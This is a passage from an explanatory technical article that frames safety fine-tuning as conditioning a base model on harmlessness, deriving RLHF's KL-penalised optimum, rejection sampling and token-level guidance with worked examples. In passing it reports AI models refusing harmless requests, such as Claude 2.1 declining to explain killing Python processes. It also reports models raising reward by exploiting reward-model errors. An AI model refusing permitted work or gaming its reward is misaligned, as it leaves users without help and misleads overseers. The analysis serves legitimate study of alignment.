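# Safety fine-tuning as conditioning a language model on a property

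## Language models, safety training and conditional probability

Safety fine-tuning is the additional training that a developer gives a pretrained language model so that it stops producing harmful answers. In terms of probability, the safe model should answer as the pretrained model would, conditional on the answer being harmless. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats the pretrained model as a prior, human preferences as evidence, and alignment as updating the prior on that evidence by Bayes' rule. An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), argues that this view is useful in practice because it separates the error of choosing the wrong target from that of approximating the right target badly.

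### How a language model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has produced so far. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the results by their sum. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. This procedure is called autoregressive generation.

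The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes out in the standard way. With x for the prompt and s_1, …, s_T for the tokens of the answer,

p0(s_1:T | x) = p0(s_1 | x) · p0(s_2 | x, s_1) · … · p0(s_T | x, s_1:T−1).

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model assigns probability 0.4 to "Paris" as the first token, 0.5 to a full stop after "Paris", and 0.9 to the end marker after the full stop. The answer "Paris." then has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. The remaining 0.82 is spread over all the other answers the model could produce, which are too many to list.

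Developers pretrain a base model by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model only continues text. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because it extends the pattern of questions. In a real example from the book, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

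Imitation also causes the safety problem. Web text contains insults, threats, private information and many false claims, and Korbak observes that the pretraining objective rewards a model for reproducing them. Better imitation therefore does not by itself make a model safer.

### Safety training in practice

According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), deployed models are usually pretrained and then trained further with some combination of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

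Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of good answers. For safety, the examples include harmful requests paired with refusals. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers exclude the prompt tokens from it so the model learns to write answers, not questions. The number of examples varies widely. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

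RLHF needs a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a complete answer as input and outputs one number, the reward. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train the network so that the difference between two rewards predicts which answer people prefer. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(r_2 − r_1)), where r_1 and r_2 are the answers' rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and if r_1 is 2 higher than r_2, the chance is about 88%. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

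If this last step maximises only expected reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search were flawless. In practice the reward also has errors, and a model can raise its score by exploiting them. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

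The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

E_q[ r(x, s_1:T) ] − β · D_KL(q ‖ p0),

where q is the model in training, E_q is an average over the answers it generates, and D_KL is a measure of difference between distributions (defined below). The coefficient β sets the price: the larger it is, the more reward the model must gain to justify a given departure from p0. In most implementations the computation is simple. One samples answers from q and averages log q − log p0 over them. Lambert reports that this penalty remains the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

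The anchor is usually the supervised fine-tuned model rather than the raw pretrained one, as *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) notes. The mathematics is the same either way, so p0 can stand for whatever model the safety step starts from, though the quality of that model matters. In a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that output diversity keeps falling without the penalty. The penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, a trade-off that is worthwhile only when the base model is already reasonably capable, because a weak anchor limits the trained model.

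The penalty also makes the ideal end point of training a reweighted copy of the base model. This reweighting amounts to conditioning, which we can show with basic probability.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A commuter keeps a record of 100 working days. The train was late on 15 of the 30 rainy days and 7 of the 70 dry days. One morning, the commuter hears that the train is late before looking outside. How likely is it to be raining?

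Only 22 of the 100 days had a late train, and 15 of those were rainy, so the answer is 15/22, or about 68%. Before the news it was 30%. Bayes' rule gives the same result from the separate probabilities:

P(rain | late) = P(late | rain) · P(rain) / P(late) = 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

The 30% is the prior and the 68% is the posterior. To get from one to the other, the commuter removed the 78 punctual days and rescaled the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The remaining days keep the same proportions relative to one another.

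Safety fine-tuning can be treated as conditioning a base model on the property "this answer is harmless". For a given prompt, this means removing the harmful answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. If harmless answers hold 80% of the base model's probability on that prompt, each of them becomes 1.25 times as likely and the harmful ones drop to zero.

Conditioning a language model exactly on harmlessness leaves the relative probabilities of harmless responses unchanged. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, one of several refusals from that period that Lambert attributes partly to models overreacting to single words. Exact conditioning could not cause this, because instructions for stopping a process and a refusal are both harmless, so the odds between them would be the same as in the base model. If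 refusals become more common relative to the instructions, either the check for harmlessness was wrong or the training did something other than conditioning.

Someone has to supply that check. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a set of written safety specifications, a prompt and an answer, and returns 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not. The paper concerns reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. The function checks only the final answer, so conditioning on it does not guarantee that the working complies.

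### Measuring how far an approximation misses

No practical method reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly on every prompt, so one needs a way to say how large the miss is. Write σ for the target distribution and q for whatever distribution a method actually delivers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D_KL(q ‖ σ) = Σ_y q(y) · log( q(y) / σ(y) ),

a sum over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and the asymmetry matters a great deal for safety.

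The KL divergence is an average over the distribution written first. D_KL(q ‖ σ), often called the reverse KL, therefore becomes very large when q puts probability on answers that the target σ nearly excludes, but it can stay fairly small when q leaves out much of what σ contains. D_KL(σ ‖ q), the forward KL, becomes large when q leaves out answers that σ contains, but increases only slightly when q puts a little probability on answers that σ nearly excludes. Machine-learning papers call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mode-covering.

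Total variation distance is simpler and does not depend on the order of the two distributions. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that q and σ give to the same event, and it equals half the sum of |q(y) − σ(y)| over all answers y.

With only two possible outcomes the arithmetic fits on one line each (natural logarithms throughout):

| Outcomes | Target σ | Approximation q | D_KL(q ‖ σ) | D_KL(σ ‖ q) | Total variation |
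|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless / harmful | 1 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| harmless / harmful | 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.0099 |
| short safe answer / detailed safe answer | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.5 |

If the target distribution rules out harmful answers, a model that gives one in every hundred answers but otherwise matches the target has infinite reverse KL, while its forward KL is only log(1/0.99), about 0.010. If the target instead allows one harmful answer in ten thousand, the reverse KL falls to about 0.036. A model that gives only the short safe answer never violates safety, but its forward KL is infinite because the target also gives the detailed safe answer.

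Total variation is the most direct distance to interpret for a safety claim. If the distance between q and σ is 0.01, any category of answer, including harmful answers, can be at most one percentage point more common under q than under σ. Whether that is good enough depends on volume, since one percentage point over a million conversations is ten thousand answers.

Supervised fine-tuning corresponds to the forward KL and penalised reinforcement learning to the reverse KL, each measured against its own target. The penalty inside RLHF is also normally a reverse KL, but measured against p0. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the forward and reverse KL for that penalty on mathematical reasoning with a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The reverse KL gave better results, probably because the forward KL kept the outputs more varied than mathematics needs. This is weak evidence for safety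 training, where variety among harmless answers is desirable.

### Judged whole, written one token at a time

Conditioning a language model is difficult mainly because the check for harmlessness applies to a finished answer, while the model has to choose each token before the answer is complete. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call the target distribution "non-causal" because the right probability for the next token depends on text the model has not yet generated.

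An answer to a question about cleaning might begin "Mixing bleach with ammonia" and continue with either "releases a toxic gas, so never do it" or quantities. The opening alone doesn't determine whether the answer is safe. Choosing the next token correctly requires knowing, for every candidate, the probability that the base model would finish harmlessly from there, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmless endings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, there are about 10^94 possible endings. Another method is to let the model finish, discard a bad answer and draw another, but this takes a lot of computation when harmless answers are rare.

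Early tokens matter especially. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) assumes that once an answer to a harmful prompt has begun as a refusal or as compliance, the base model increasingly favours text that continues the same way. The paper draws on earlier findings that a base model forced to open with a refusal tends to keep refusing. If the assumption holds, later tokens will not usually correct a misjudgement made in the first few, when there is the least text to judge by.

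### Notation

The symbols mostly follow Zhao and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p0 | the base model, read as a distribution over answers |
| x | the prompt |
| s_1:T, s_1:t | the complete answer; its first t tokens |
| A | the property, a yes-or-no condition on a complete answer |
| φ | the potential, a non-negative score of a complete answer (1 or 0 for a yes-or-no property) |
| σ | the target distribution, or posterior: p0 reweighted by φ and rescaled |
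| Z(x) | the normalising constant, p0's average potential on prompt x; for a yes-or-no property, the chance that its answer satisfies A |
| h_t | the exact expected potential after t tokens if p0 writes the rest; for a yes-or-no property, the chance that A will hold |
| ψ_t | a learned estimate of h_t |
| q | any sampler or trained model that approximates σ |

The potential for a reward r is φ = exp(r/β), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Some papers write exp(βr) instead, so β in their formulas corresponds to 1/β here.

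## The base model's posterior given a property

Write s for a complete answer to prompt x. The base model's posterior given the property A is

σ(s | x) = p0(s | x) · 1[A] / Z(x),

where 1[A] is 1 if s has the property and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) is the sum of p0(s | x) over all answers that have it. This is Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior. A finished answer either has the property or lacks it, so the likelihood is 1 or 0, and Z(x) is the overall chance that the base model's answer has it.

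Suppose a user sends a risky prompt and the base model has only four possible answers. It opens with "Sure" with probability 0.8 and with "Sorry" with probability 0.2. After "Sure" the answer ends safely with chance 0.25, and after "Sorry" with chance 0.95. (Occasionally the model apologises and then gives the dangerous details anyway.)

| Answer | Base model p0 | Posterior σ |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure", safe | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.39 ≈ 0.51 |
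| "Sure", harmful | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0 |
| "Sorry", safe | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.39 ≈ 0.49 |
| "Sorry", harmful | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0 |

Here Z = 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39. The chance of opening with "Sure" falls only from 0.80 to 0.51, because the condition does not favor refusals. The two safe answers keep their base-model ratio of 20 to 19. A developer who wants the model to refuse this prompt nearly every time needs to condition on a different property.

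### Rejection sampling and the size of Z

Discarding bad answers and drawing again until one passes is called rejection sampling, and it samples from σ exactly. A particular safe answer comes out on the first try with probability p0(s | x). It comes out on the second with probability (1 − Z) · p0(s | x), since the first try must fail, and so on. The total is

p0(s | x) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p0(s | x) / Z,

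which is σ(s | x). The drawback that *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out is the cost. On average the method needs 1/Z tries. That is about 2.6 in the four-answer example, but 1,000 when Z is 0.001, and in that case one run in ten takes more than 2,300.

Z depends on the prompt as well as the model. It is close to 1 for a request for a soup recipe, but may be very small for a request for help with a poisoning. Mathematics is a cleaner case because a computer can check the property. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) conditioned a language model on producing proofs that pass Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They called a problem easy if at least 80% of a model's attempts passed and hard if fewer than 20% did. Rejection sampling therefore needs at most 1.25 tries on average for an easy problem and more than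 five for a hard one, with no upper limit.

If Z is zero, the formula divides by zero and no posterior exists. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* when they conditioned models on answers that a scorer rated as factually reliable, because the base model had almost no such answers for some prompts. They mixed a fixed abstention into the base model with a small weight ε and counted abstaining as always acceptable, so Z is always at least ε.

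The same method works for safety, with a standard refusal as the abstention. With ε = 0.01, the added refusal takes up 2.5% of the posterior when Z is 0.39, but 91% when Z is 0.001. The model therefore refuses mostly on prompts where the base model gives other harmless responses little probability.

### The smallest change that makes every answer safe

Many distributions contain only safe answers, including the one that always answers "Sorry". Of these, σ is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

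*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) defined the target for a language model as the distribution that satisfies the constraints with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. This generalises E. T. Jaynes's maximum entropy principle of 1957, which picks the least specific distribution that fits the known constraints. The paper also allows constraints on proportions, for example that half of all generated texts mention a female character. A yes-or-no check on single answers can't express such a requirement, so conditioning on a property covers only part of what a developer might want.

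Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that σ is the closest safe distribution. Let q be any distribution that contains only safe answers. On each of those answers p0 equals Z · σ, by the definition of σ. Therefore

D_KL(q ‖ p0) = Σ q · log( q / (Z · σ) ) = D_KL(q ‖ σ) + log(1/Z).

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is zero when q = σ and positive otherwise. So σ is the unique minimum, and its distance from the base model is −log Z.

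In the four-answer example, the minimum is −log 0.39, or 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The value is 1.66 nats for a model that always gives the safe "Sorry" answer and 1.61 nats for one that always gives the safe "Sure" answer.

The minimum KL divergence is also the logarithm of the average number of tries that rejection sampling needs. For a prompt with Z = 0.001, it is 6.9 nats however well the developer trains the model. A single KL figure averaged over many prompts is therefore a poor guide to safety training. It can look reassuringly small because most prompts are innocuous and require almost no change, or alarmingly large on a set of harmful prompts where the condition requires a large change.

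### The same distribution from a penalised reward

RLHF starts from a reward instead of a condition. Write its penalised objective as

J(q) = E_q[r] − β · D_KL(q ‖ p0).

Suppose the reward r has an upper bound, and define

σ_β(s | x) = p0(s | x) · exp(r(x, s)/β) / Z_β(x),

where Z_β(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. The claim is that σ_β is the one distribution that maximises J. To prove it, take logarithms of the definition:

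log σ_β = log p0 + r/β − log Z_β.

Now insert this into the KL divergence from q to σ_β:

D_KL(q ‖ σ_β) = E_q[log q − log σ_β]
= E_q[log q − log p0] − E_q[r]/β + log Z_β
= D_KL(q ‖ p0) − E_q[r]/β + log Z_β
= log Z_β − J(q)/β.

Rearranged, this reads

J(q) = β · log Z_β − β · D_KL(q ‖ σ_β).

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so J reaches its maximum, β · log Z_β, only at q = σ_β.

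*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also finds σ_β, but by calculus. It adds a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiates with respect to each probability and sets the result to zero. The longer identity is more useful because it also applies to models that don't reach the optimum. Any model's RLHF objective is below the maximum by exactly β times the model's reverse KL divergence from σ_β. If a network cannot represent σ_β, perfect training would produce the distribution with the smallest such divergence among those the network can represent.

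Korbak and colleagues identify this as variational inference, a statistical method that approximates a posterior by optimising a simpler distribution towards it. Sampling methods can approximate the same posterior without any training. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use the equivalence in *Agentic Monte Carlo* to steer agents built on proprietary models whose weights they cannot change.

It remains to connect the reward with the hard condition. Let r be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. Every safe answer then gets the factor e^(1/β) and every harmful one the factor 1, so the harmful share of σ_β is

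(1 − Z) / [(1 − Z) + Z · e^(1/β)].

As β goes to zero the exponential grows without limit and this share goes to zero. The safe answers have the same proportions among themselves at every β, since they all receive the same factor. So σ_β approaches σ. Dymetman shows that the total variation distance between the two is equal to the harmful share, which makes the approach easy to follow in the four-answer example:

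| β | Odds factor for safe answers, e^(1/β) | Harmful share of σ_β | KL divergence from p0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reward | 1 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 37% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 17% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.007% | 0.94 |
| limit as β → 0 | unlimited | 0 | 0.94 |

The forward KL divergence, D_KL(σ ‖ σ_β), goes to zero as well. The reverse divergence, D_KL(σ_β ‖ σ), is infinite at every positive β, because σ_β always gives some probability to harmful outputs and σ gives them none.

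### A reward as evidence, and β as its strength

What the model conditions on is clear for a yes-or-no property but less clear for a numerical reward such as 3.7, because exp(r/β) can exceed 1 and so cannot be a probability.

*Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* solves this by rescaling. Divide exp(r/β) by its largest possible value M. The result lies between 0 and 1, so one can imagine a judge who reads each finished answer and accepts it with that probability. Conditioning on "the judge accepts" gives

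p0 · (exp(r/β)/M) / Σ p0 · (exp(r/β)/M),

and M cancels, which leaves σ_β. Any reward with an upper bound therefore amounts to evidence for some yes-or-no event. Nobody needs to know M to define the posterior, though actual rejection sampling would need it.

The reward determines whether "the judge accepts" means anything like "the answer is harmless". Korbak and colleagues describe the case where the two match perfectly. If r is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the judge accepts with exactly that probability. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the probability, as though two independent judges both had to accept. Suppose a classifier gives one answer a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and another 0.5. Its score favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and about 357 at β = 0.1, even though the classifier scored each answer only once.

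The same is true of rewards learned from human comparisons. A reward gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference for the better answer. It multiplies that answer's relative odds by 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1.

With a yes-or-no reward, σ_β approaches the base model conditioned on being safe as β shrinks, which keeps all the variety among safe answers. With a graded reward, it approaches the base model conditioned on getting the highest score. Only one answer may get that score, and then even the exact target lacks the variety that the KL penalty is meant to preserve.

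The right β also depends on where the base model starts. To make a share μ of answers safe, Dymetman derives

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − Z)/Z ).

The evidence must equal the difference between the target log-odds and the base model's log-odds. For a target of 90%, β must be about 0.23 when the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 when it succeeds half the time. A base model that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no reward. Dymetman points out that β means little when one compares different base models, but the formula also applies to different prompts for one model. In the four-answer example, β ≈ 0.104 leaves one harmful answer in 10,000. On a prompt with Z = 0.01, the same β leaves about 63 in 10,000. Even perfect RLHF with a yes-or-no reward would therefore be least safe on the prompts where the base model is most harmful.

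This view also explains part of a pattern that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward during RLHF grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For weak evidence, σ_β follows the same relation. If V is the variance of the reward under the base model, expected reward rises by about V/β and the KL divergence by about V/(2β²), so the gain in reward is about √(2 · V · KL). In the four-answer example, this approximation is accurate to within 0.01 for β ≥ 0.5. However, the relation describes the target distributions, which a model in training need not follow.

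### Does reward maximisation collapse without the penalty?

Korbak and colleagues defend the KL term by arguing that an ideal reward maximiser produces only the top-scoring answers. They also note that, in practice, reinforcement learning without the KL term tends to make text less fluent and more repetitive, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term, not the reward maximisation.

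The claim about the optimum is correct, but a yes-or-no reward can have many optima. In the four-answer example, every split between the two safe answers earns the maximum reward of 1, so always refusing and σ itself are both optimal. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over this set. Maximising reward therefore doesn't determine whether the model keeps its variety of safe answers, which depends on how training proceeds.

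Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that question in an idealised model. The model has one adjustable number per complete answer, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. For two answers i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, they prove that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. If both answers are safe, the right-hand side becomes (p_i − p_j) · (1 − m), where m is the share of safe answers so far. The likelier answer pulls ahead although the two are equally good, and its growing lead speeds it up.

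Collapse, which the paper calls inevitable, slows a great deal as training succeeds because the factor 1 − m shrinks. In the four-answer example, solving these equations from the base model's probabilities gives a split of about 59 to 41 between the two safe answers when 99% of answers are safe, compared with 51 to 49 under σ. A model that stops there has a distorted distribution but has not collapsed. A larger initial gap would widen faster.

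Real networks share their parameters across answers, so the equations are not enough to predict what happens in practice. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Lean problems. Without a KL penalty, the trained model was much more likely than its starting model to prove a test problem at the first attempt. But by 16 attempts per problem, the starting model had overtaken it, because the trained model could no longer find some proofs that the starting model could. On one problem they examined closely, the trained model produced the same proof 16 times. With a strong penalty (β = 0.1), efficiency improved less, but only three problems became unsolvable within the sampling budget. These results support Korbak and colleagues on the loss of variety, though the unpenalised model was hardly degenerate, since it did better than the starting model on any single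 attempt.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning naturally stays fairly close to the base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. They argue that it tends to find solutions with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. With a yes-or-no reward, the solution with the smallest divergence is σ. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and attributes this to training on the model's own current outputs rather than to the KL term.

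These results weaken the case that the penalty alone keeps a model from drifting. They are consistent with the Lean experiment because a model can keep its old skills and still lose variety on its training prompts. Drifting less than under supervised fine-tuning is also a modest standard.

Developers can also limit drift by stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models against one reward model and scored them with another, which stood in for human judgement. The second score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured in KL divergence. The KL penalty therefore acted much like stopping early, although according to the paper this may be sensitive to the training settings.

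*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts early stopping as an implicit form of KL regularisation, but notes that the KL-penalised models earned more of the reward they trained on, so they must have learned different behaviour. Early stopping limits how far a model moves from the base model without determining the direction. Among all distributions at a given distance from the base model, the one with the highest expected reward is a σ_β, and an interrupted training run is not guaranteed to reach it.

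A weak penalty has a related problem. By the identity for J, a model that misses σ_β loses only β times its divergence from it, so a small β makes lost variety cheap. Take β = 0.1 in the four-answer example and compare three models:

| Model | Expected reward | KL divergence from p0 (nats) | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| the posterior σ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.906 |
| always the safe "Sorry" answer | 1.00 | 1.66 | 0.834 |
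| safe answers in σ's proportions, 15% harmful | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.805 |

If training cannot reach σ and ends at one of the other two, the objective favours constant refusal. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness in mathematical training. Under a reverse KL penalty, a model can narrow its output to a few familiar solutions with only a small penalty.

Dymetman demonstrates the effect in a case small enough to compute exactly. A three-token sequence earns the reward if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model's last token depends only on the middle one, so the model cannot represent σ. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. As β shrank further, its total variation distance from σ settled near 0.67, although another model with the same restriction came within about 0.37.

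Even when Dymetman removed the restriction, so that the model could represent σ perfectly, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. The steep early gains from validity moved the model towards a single sequence before it could get near σ. Starting from the solution for a moderate β and then lowering β prevented much of the collapse.

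## Conditioning one token at a time

Sampling from the posterior σ one token at a time requires knowing, at every step, the probability that the base model will finish the answer harmlessly from there.

For a general potential φ, this quantity is the h-function, the expected potential of the finished answer if p0 writes everything after the first t tokens:

h_t(s_1:t) = Σ p0(s_t+1:T | s_1:t) · φ(s_1:T).

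The sum covers every possible ending. The formulas can omit the prompt x because it stays fixed. Before the first token, h_0 is the normalising constant Z. After the last token, no endings remain to average over, so h_T equals φ. In the four-answer example, h starts at 0.39, moves to 0.25 after "Sure" or 0.95 after "Sorry", and ends at 1 for a safe answer or 0 for a harmful one.

### The exact next-token rule

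The probability that an answer drawn from σ begins with s_1:t is the sum of σ over all answers with that beginning. The base model's probability of the beginning is a common factor, and what remains is h_t:

σ(s_1:t) = p0(s_1:t) · h_t(s_1:t) / Z.

Dividing this by the same expression for the first t − 1 tokens cancels Z and gives the next-token probability:

σ(s_t | s_1:t−1) = p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) · h_t(s_1:t) / h_t−1(s_1:t−1).

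A token's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the chance of success after the token and divided by the chance before it. For "Sure" this is 0.80 × 0.25/0.39 ≈ 0.51, and for "Sorry" it is 0.20 × 0.95/0.39 ≈ 0.49. After "Sure", the safe ending gets probability 0.25 × 1/0.25 = 1 and the harmful one gets 0.75 × 0/0.25 = 0.

Multiplying the rule over a whole answer recovers the posterior. The base model's factors multiply to p0(s_1:T), and the ratios multiply to

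(h_1/h_0) · (h_2/h_1) · … · (h_T/h_T−1) = h_T/h_0 = φ/Z.

Every intermediate h-value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and only the first and last remain. The product is p0 · φ/Z, which is σ.

In practice, one can apply the rule by adding log h_t to the number that the model computes for each candidate token before the softmax. The softmax then does the division by h_t−1 automatically, because of an averaging property:

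h_t−1(s_1:t−1) = Σ p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) · h_t(s_1:t),

where the sum covers all candidates for token t. In the example, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.39. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value is always its current value. While the base model writes, h goes up and down but has no tendency to do either. Under σ it does tend to rise. The average value in the example goes from 0.39 to 0.59 after the first token and then to 1.

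*Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* points out that the cancellation works for any positive function with the averaging property. The function's final values determine which target the process reaches. A learned estimate of h usually lacks the averaging property, so its errors may not cancel.

### Doob's h-transform

The rule is much older than language models. It is a case of Doob's h-transform, which conditions any Markov process on a final event. A Markov process is one whose next state depends only on its present state. A language model is a Markov process if the state is the whole text so far.

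Let P(x → y) be the chance of moving from state x to state y, and let h(x) be the chance that the event eventually happens from x. The conditioned process moves with probability

P(x → y) · h(y)/h(x).

A gambler bets one coin at a time on fair tosses and stops on reaching zero or four coins. From x coins, the chance of reaching four is x/4. Among gamblers who reach four, those with two coins win the next toss with probability 0.5 × 0.75/0.5 = 0.75, and those with one coin always win it, since a loss would have ended the game at zero. Knowing how the game ended makes the fair tosses look biased.

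The same transform can steer diffusion models, which produce a sample by removing noise or masking in many small steps. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that fills in masked letters of DNA or protein sequences, multiplying each transition probability by a ratio of h-values, as for text. Continuous data has no list of next states to reweight, so *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds the gradient of log h to each step, which pushes the sample towards states with a better chance of success.

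### The soft value function

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the logarithm of h. When the potential comes from a reward, so that φ = exp(r/β), the soft value function is

V_t = β · log h_t.

At the end of the answer V_T is simply the reward. To get a recursion for the earlier values, substitute h = exp(V/β) into the averaging property and take logarithms:

V_t−1 = β · log Σ p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) · exp(V_t/β).

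This is the soft Bellman recursion, which Zhao and colleagues also derive from the averaging property. An ordinary Bellman recursion takes the value of the best next action. The soft version gives a value between that maximum and the base model's average, approaching the maximum as β goes to zero and the average as β grows. V_t is also the highest value of the RLHF objective that any model can achieve over the rest of the answer, counting the expected reward and the remaining KL penalty.

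The soft value differs from ordinary expected reward. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) and *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) use expected reward, defining a partial answer's value as the average reward if the base model finishes it. Both multiply each token's probability by exp(λ · value) and rescale, with λ setting the strength. For a yes-or-no safety reward, the value is the expected safety h_t, so this method multiplies by exp(λ · h_t), while conditioning multiplies by h_t.

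The difference is large in the four-answer example. The table compares this tilting with the soft value at the same strength, λ = 1/β.

| λ | "Sure", tilting by expected safety | Harmful answers | "Sure", soft value | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 61% | 0.80 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 15% | 0.60 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.2% | 0.52 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.0003% | 0.51 | 0.007% |

At high strength, both methods remove nearly all harmful answers. But tilting by expected safety also removes nearly all the safe answers that open with "Sure", so the model almost always apologises. A developer may be happy with that on a dangerous prompt, but conditioning the base model on harmlessness would keep both kinds of safe answer.

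Tilting by expected reward is the right policy when one steers only the next token and the base model writes the rest. In that case, "Sure" would lead to harm three times out of four. When steering continues to the end, later steps remove the harmful endings, so the base model's average reward after "Sure" underestimates how well the response will turn out.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that tilting by expected reward instead of the soft value can also lower the reward. In its example, the left branch of a tree always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. Tilting by expected reward therefore favors the left branch more strongly as β shrinks, and the reward approaches 0.1. Tilting by the soft value favors the right branch when β is small, because the steered model can then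 choose the ending with a reward of 1. If the base model takes each branch half the time and β is 0.1, the model goes left 62% of the time when tilted by expected reward and 0.25% of the time when tilted by the soft value.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, Q♯ and the Controlled Decoding baseline differed less in accuracy than in KL divergence from the base model. When guiding Llama 3 8B on grade-school problems, Q♯ got 78.4% right and the baseline 77.8%, but their KL divergences were 2.65 and 6.39. On harder problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies were 46.7% and 45.3% and the divergences 8.69 and 26.8. According to the paper, the two methods also differ in how they collect data and fit their estimates, so the formula may not explain the whole gap.

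### Why blocking bad tokens is not conditioning

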